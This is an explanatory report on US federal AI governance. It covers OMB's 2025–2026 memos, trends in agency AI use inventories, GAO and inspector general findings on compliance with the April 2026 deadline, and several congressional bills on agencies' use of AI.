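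The argument that officials close to the mission judge risk better is convincing on what could go wrong and how badly, but less so on who should accept the risk. For example, an official responsible for processing claims quickly benefits from a tool that speeds them up, while claimants bear the harm from its mistakes. OMB provides a check by having an independent reviewer comment, but the reviewer cannot stop the official from signing. Closeness to the mission is also no reason for agencies to differ in how they record a decision or whom they tell. OMB could have left the judgment with these officials and still required all agencies to use the same waiver form and follow the same reporting rule.

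Brookings emphasizes continuity more, arguing that OMB reinforced the existing structure when it could have dismantled it, so agencies can rely on the experts they hired and the review processes they set up under Biden. This helps consistency over time and fits both parties' support for common principles since 2020. Langevin also acknowledges that agencies struggled to apply AI policies consistently before 2025. But the case for continuity is based on which offices exist. It is weaker for determinations and pilots, where agencies can now act with less scrutiny than M-24-10 required.

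### Later instructions on AI

On the same day as M-25-21, OMB issued M-25-22, a companion memo on buying AI that replaced one from 2024. The memo, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), signed by OMB director Russell Vought, requires agencies to obtain effective and trustworthy AI in a timely and cost-effective manner. It applies to solicitations issued after 1 October 2025. According to Hunton's summary, contracts should stop vendors from training AI on government data without explicit consent, guard against dependence on one supplier, and let the agency monitor the system's performance and risks. Contracts must also comply with the minimum practices for high-impact AI. Most of this supports M-25-21, because an agency can't test or monitor a product properly without a contractual right to the necessary information.

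OMB added separate duties on 11 December 2025 with M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memo carries out President Trump's order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" and requires the large language models that agencies buy to meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Agencies must write these principles into new contracts and, where practicable, existing ones. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies and give staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles. The memo expires after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

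M-26-04 applies to any language model that an agency buys, however the agency uses it. It therefore covers the tool that summarizes internal policy documents, if the agency bought it, even though the minimum practices don't apply to that tool. For every such model, the agency must request the vendor's acceptable use policy, a technical summary such as a model card, guidance for users and a channel for feedback. Vendors often have these already, so the burden should be modest. Depending on its planned use, an agency can ask for more, such as the results of bias tests. But the basic requirements depend on the type of software, whereas the minimum practices in M-25-21 depend on the consequences of using it.

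M-25-21 appears to remain in force in December 2026. The White House's list of OMB memos still included it in July 2026, with no amendment or replacement, and Wilkinson treated it as the governing memo in October. In September 2026, Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their policy documents. *AI by any other name?* (Dickey) notes that existing legal definitions stay the same for now. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that agencies have mostly complied, but several departments' websites still use both terms. The order defines its new term through a different statute from the one behind M-25-21, so an agency that swaps the words in its own policy could change which software the policy covers.

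### Whether the layers overlap

A benefits agency that buys a language model to help decide claims must now complete an impact assessment under M-25-21, negotiate contract terms under M-25-22 and collect vendor documents under M-26-04. It also needs a security authorization and possibly a privacy impact assessment. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* raises the question of whether the model's outputs are federal records. That depends partly on whether the agency relies on them in making decisions, which is similar to the principal basis test but not the same.

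Much of this is not duplication. The records guidance explains an existing law and states that it has no role in AI governance. OPM's hiring advice is one more document to read, but it gives agencies a single interpretation of a test they had been applying in different ways. FedScoop reports that the advice also covers quality checks before a job offer.

The memos overlap most clearly in what agencies must find out about a product. M-25-21 calls for a summary of the data used to develop and test a high-impact system, M-25-22 for evidence of performance and risk, and M-26-04 for a technical summary that often describes training, known risks and test scores. M-25-21 also requires a channel for users' feedback on the AI use in general, and M-26-04 requires one for feedback on biased outputs. Langevin writes that her organization had already found AI guidance hard to navigate on top of the ordinary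 procurement rules, especially on when in a purchase an agency should assess risk. Guidance on responsible use is again spread over several documents, and to that extent OMB has recreated the problem the Task Force described.

OMB has given agencies some ways to limit the repetition. M-25-21 directs them to reuse one another's assessments of AI performance, and M-26-04 lets them use vendors' disclosures more broadly when they compare offers. But a privacy and civil rights review for one mission may not hold for another, a risk Bowman raised about Homeland Security's plans to share models. An agency could safely keep one file of facts about a product and write a new assessment for each consequential use, which OMB permits but does not require.

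## What happened in agencies and in Congress

Overlapping paperwork takes staff time, but this doesn't show that it has kept agencies from using AI that would have helped them. The Trump administration said that it had. When OMB replaced M-24-10 in April 2025, the federal chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, said in a White House release that agencies had experienced "a widening gap in adopting AI and modernizing government technology". He blamed this largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

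The release gives no figures, and Barbaccia did not say whom the agencies were falling behind. He also spoke of bureaucracy in general and did not name M-24-10, so he could be right about the rules for buying software even if he is wrong about the minimum practices, for which the evidence is quite different.

### What the inventories count

The use case inventories are the main public record of how much AI agencies use.

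| | 2023 | 2024, first release | 2024, fuller release | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reported uses | 710 | 1,757 | 2,133 | 3,611 |
| Rights- or safety-impacting, later high-impact | Not comparable | 227 | 351 | 445 |
| Extensions | None | 206 | No updated figure | Abolished |
| Presumed high-impact, then ruled out | No such label | No such label | No such label | 110 |

There are two totals for federal AI use cases in 2024 because the first left out several agencies, including the Departments of Transportation and Education, as BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* explains. PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies* gives the later total. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) used the early total to calculate growth of 105 percent in 2025, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across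 the federal government* (2026) used the later one and got 69 percent, which is the better figure. OMB does not appear to have published an inventory for 2026. None of these totals includes the Department of Defense, which had 378 uses in February 2026 according to the Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

On these figures, the number of uses tripled in the year OMB issued M-24-10, then grew more slowly in the year it issued the lighter memo. This is evidence against the view that M-24-10 halted adoption, though it doesn't show that stricter rules speed adoption up.

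Part of the growth came from better reporting. NASA went from 18 reported uses to 425, more than a quarter of the government-wide increase, and a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had started listing research uses it had previously left out. Without NASA, the total rose by about 51 percent. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* also reports that Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings study, said the rise probably came from both better reporting and new uses, and also from NASA. Her study found that some agencies had listed ordinary statistical programming languages as AI uses while others had not.

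The technology changed too. At 11 agencies that GAO examined, uses of generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. Agencies would probably have wanted these tools under either memo. An inventory also counts a chatbot open to 10,000 employees the same as a trial in one office. An OMB official said that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had deployed a major chatbot on that scale in 2025. Some of that growth may barely show up in the main count, because OMB now lets agencies report certain commercial products separately. A tool that an agency abandoned because of the rules may never have been listed.

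A somewhat better test compares uses that carried extra duties with uses that did not. If the minimum practices discouraged agencies from using AI, the first group should have grown more slowly. Uses in the strict categories did grow more slowly, rising by 27 percent from 2024 to 2025, while all other uses rose by 78 percent, or about 55 percent without NASA. However, the strict category also became narrower in 2025. Adding back the 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then ruled out raises its growth to 58 percent, roughly the rate for other uses without NASA. That correction is rough because agencies could also rule uses out in 2024 and OMB did not count those, so the inventories are not enough to tell whether the practices discouraged agencies.

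MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700* reports that OMB gave agencies up to an extra year to apply at least some safeguards to 206 of the 227 rights- or safety-impacting uses in the first release. Independent evaluation and impact assessment were among the practices that agencies most often needed more time for, so the burden was real. But agencies could keep using the AI during an extension, and OMB rescinded the memo requiring the safeguards, M-24-10, before most of the extra time had run out, so the memo had little chance to restrict those uses.

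### What officials name as obstacles

GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) comes closer to testing Barbaccia's explanation. Between June 2024 and July 2025, GAO collected views from officials at 12 agencies that had publicly reported generative AI uses. Officials at 10 of them said that existing federal policy might not account for generative AI or could be an obstacle to adopting it. Eight agencies reported trouble getting computing power and other technical resources, seven reported funding problems, and six reported difficulty finding or training skilled staff.

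The ten-out-of-twelve figure supports Barbaccia less strongly than it seems to. The policies GAO describes are mainly those on cybersecurity, privacy and buying technology. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) said that privacy policy can stop them sharing information with other agencies. VA, NASA and the General Services Administration reported delays while cloud products went through FedRAMP approval. These rules are older than M-24-10, and OMB did not remove them when it replaced that memo.

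GAO counted how many agencies mentioned each problem but did not measure how long it delayed them or identify which projects it stopped. All 12 agencies had already reported some use of generative AI, so the sample leaves out any agency that the rules had deterred completely.

Brookings reached a similar view from interviews with technologists from eight agencies. It describes a risk-averse culture, slow purchasing and a budget process that starts a year and a half before the money arrives. Just under 3 percent of the more than 56,000 federal job advertisements for technical staff since 2016 mentioned AI skills. An agency that wants to collect public feedback on an AI tool may need approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which can take six to nine months.

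That example points to a drawback in the Task Force's advice that lawmakers build AI rules on existing information law. The Paperwork Reduction Act is part of that law, in the same chapter of the US Code. Building on existing law would avoid creating a second set of rules, but agencies would still face the delays that the current rules cause.

In other respects the obstacles match the Task Force's emphasis on old computer systems, data and skills, which a memo on AI risk cannot fix. When GAO looked at AI purchasing in 2026, some officials said they struggled to find data scientists who could evaluate contractors' proposals and to understand the costs of AI, according to the summary in beSpacific's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*. GAO recommended that four agencies, including the Department of Defense and VA, systematically collect lessons from their purchases so that others could use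 them, and all four agreed.

In *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025), GAO found 94 current AI requirements in five laws, six executive orders and three guidance documents. Many of them bind a single body, such as the General Services Administration, which must run an AI center for the whole government, so the total overstates how many apply to a typical agency. GAO's summary groups the duties of agencies in general under nine headings, including the yearly inventory, a Chief AI Officer and a published AI strategy.

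Agencies also have not always followed the requirements, and the ones they ignore do little to slow them down. In December 2023, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies on carrying out federal AI requirements. By July 2025, three agencies had implemented four of them.

On privacy, the complaint is about too little guidance. GAO asked a panel of experts to identify the main privacy challenges in agencies' use of AI, and they named ten. HSToday's *GAO: Gaps in Federal AI Privacy Guidance Prompt Call for OMB Action* reports that OMB's guidance gave direction on two and did not fully address the other eight. An official who does not know which privacy risks to check may well decide it is safest to do nothing.

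In August 2026, FedScoop reported OPM's complaint that agencies were overly cautious about AI in hiring. This is the most direct evidence that the minimum practices themselves discouraged adoption. It is an official's impression, from an agency that wants more AI in hiring, but it is plausible. The complaint concerns M-25-21, the memo that was meant to remove the problem. Although that memo imposed fewer duties, agencies were cautious because they could not tell which uses the minimum practices covered.

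So Barbaccia was probably right that purchasing rules and other procedures slow agencies down, but there is much less evidence that M-24-10's safeguards did.

### The April 2026 deadline

OMB does not appear to have published how many agencies met the 3 April 2026 deadline to apply the minimum practices to high-impact AI or stop using it. The best substitute is FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, for which reporters contacted 28 agencies and checked their inventories that month. The article gives no overall pass rate either, and the answers reporters received are hard to total.

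The Department of Labor reported full compliance and said it had paused or discontinued any use that did not comply. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which accounts for 215 of the 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory, also said it had complied. It filled in the required fields for 90 deployed uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams, and either retired four others or moved them back to development.

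Other agencies' inventories did not fully match what the agencies said. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory listed the monitoring plan as in progress and the independent review as incomplete. The State Department's inventory had no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses. The Environmental Protection Agency had one deployed high-impact use that did not yet meet all the requirements. The Departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had neither answered FedScoop nor posted updated inventories. Homeland Security had been working under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. Some of these agencies may have caught up since.

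Some agencies removed the duties by relabeling their AI uses. The Department of Energy reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at a national laboratory as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. These may well be corrections, since it is odd to call an office assistant high-impact. The more troubling cases are in law enforcement. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found 32 that had lost their strict label, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. They include software that helps FBI field offices sort threats by urgency. Eight uses gained the strict label. In more than half of the downgrades, the agency's reason was that the output was not the principal basis for a decision.

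Two parts of the Department of Homeland Security apply that test differently, although the Task Force wanted agencies to follow common principles. According to Brookings, Immigration and Customs Enforcement did not count a use as high-impact if its output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection marked such uses as high-impact, while noting that the output was not the sole basis for action.

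Agencies rarely used waivers. FedScoop found that the Department of Energy was one of the only agencies using one. It had excused a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, although the tool was not classed as high-impact and so did not need a waiver. Waivers exist partly for cases where the required practices would stop valuable work, so one might expect more of them if that were happening. But relabeling a use or leaving the paperwork unfinished is easier than using a waiver. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information on safeguards, though its figure may predate some of the April updates.

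Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, found VA's 2025 disclosures less detailed than those of the year before. She told FedScoop that VA might be taking the same care and publishing less about it, but that she had "a lot less confidence" that it was.

### A fraud pilot at the Small Business Administration

An inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, can examine more than the agency reports in its inventory. In September 2026, the inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small firms, published an advisory on how the agency was carrying out OMB's requirements. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the SBA was piloting several AI models but had not convened its AI governance board or set up a process for identifying high-impact uses. It also had no finished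 AI strategy and no policy on generative AI.

The SBA's inventory omitted a pilot that looked for fraud in pandemic relief loans. The inspector general believed that the pilot met OMB's definition of high-impact AI. According to the advisory, managers said that it did not qualify, "even though the model would be potentially flagging loans as fraudulent". The managers may have a point, since much depends on what happens after a loan is flagged. But OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes detecting fraud in government services, so if the pilot falls under that heading, the agency needed a written determination to rule it out. M-25-21 relaxes the practices required for high-impact AI only for pilots that the Chief AI Officer has certified.

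In April, the SBA had been among the agencies that reported no high-impact uses of AI. Given this advisory, such a report is weak evidence that an agency has none, since an agency with no process for finding high-impact uses will not find any.

The advisory concerns missing controls, and FedScoop's account mentions no borrower whom the model wrongly accused. This is also a single case, from an agency that published its first inventory only in March 2026. Still, the SBA began the pilot without the governance, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that governance rules hold adoption back. Its managers said they had spent the year on computer infrastructure, cloud services and network reliability to prepare for more advanced tools, the kind of work the Task Force thought agencies needed. The SBA agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including a process for collecting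 every AI use and a better one for spotting high-impact uses.

### Bills on agencies' use of AI

Three bills in the Congress of 2023 and 2024 would have put parts of this system into law. Their sponsors introduced them before the Task Force reported, so they were not a response to its advice. All three lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

The *Federal AI Governance and Transparency Act* was the bill closest to the Task Force's advice. Its proposed addition to the federal information laws opens with a set of purposes for how agencies design, buy, use and oversee AI, beginning with consistency with the Constitution and other law. These purposes closely match the Task Force's request for core principles that build on existing law. The bill would also have made the principles more durable than those in an OMB memo.

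The PREPARED for AI Act dealt with purchasing. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat who then chaired the Senate's homeland security and governmental affairs committee, introduced it in June 2024. The bill would have required agencies to assess and address the risks of AI before buying or deploying it, test it, and put safety and security terms in contracts, according to ExecutiveGov (2024). Agencies would also have piloted more flexible ways to buy. The bill thus addressed the half of Barbaccia's complaint that concerned outdated procurement, while keeping safeguards. But its risk checks resemble those in OMB's memos, so agencies could have faced the duplicate requirements the Task Force warned about unless OMB merged the two. The committee published its report on the bill, *Senate Report 118-291* (2024), on 16 December 2024, the day before the Task Force delivered its own. Congress Docket's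 *PREPARED for AI Act* (2024) lists no later action.

Peters and John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in July 2023. It would mainly have required Chief AI Officers, AI governance boards and a council of the officers. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs gave the council the job of overseeing compliance with government-wide requirements, including the inventories. A House version followed in June 2024. Government Executive's *Senate bill mandating agency chief AI officers gets House companion* (2024) described it as codifying several aspects of OMB's guidance. Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican who sponsored the House version with the Virginia Democrat Gerry Connolly, argued in ExecutiveGov (2024) that "codifying consistency" would help agencies coordinate. The Senate bill's last recorded step was a committee report in September 2024,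 according to Congress Docket's *AI LEAD Act* (2023).

The bill served the Task Force's aim of consistency, but it now looks less urgent. OMB kept these offices in M-25-21 although no law required it to, and a law about offices would not by itself have preserved the duties OMB dropped, such as notice and disparity tests.

None of the three bills appears to have a direct successor in the current Congress. A bill introduced in September 2025 is also called the AI LEAD Act, but it would set legal standards for AI products and is unrelated to the earlier bill (AIP, *AI LEAD Act of 2025*, 2025).

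In June 2026, Obernolte, who had chaired the Task Force, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of nearly 270 pages called the Great American AI Act. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft would have GAO evaluate agencies' progress in adopting AI, identify laws and regulations that directly affect AI innovation, and recommend changes. Such a study could supply much of the evidence missing from the dispute over bureaucracy, particularly if GAO asked which projects agencies had abandoned and why. It would not set common principles for agencies or create a right of appeal.

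The two sponsors have so far introduced only one part of the draft, the FRONTIER Act. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes it as requiring independent audits and transparency reports from the largest AI developers, so it does not concern agencies' own use of AI. The House referred the bill to committee on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending there. In May 2026 the House Small Business Committee advanced a narrower bill that does concern agency use. It would require only the SBA to report on its AI every year.
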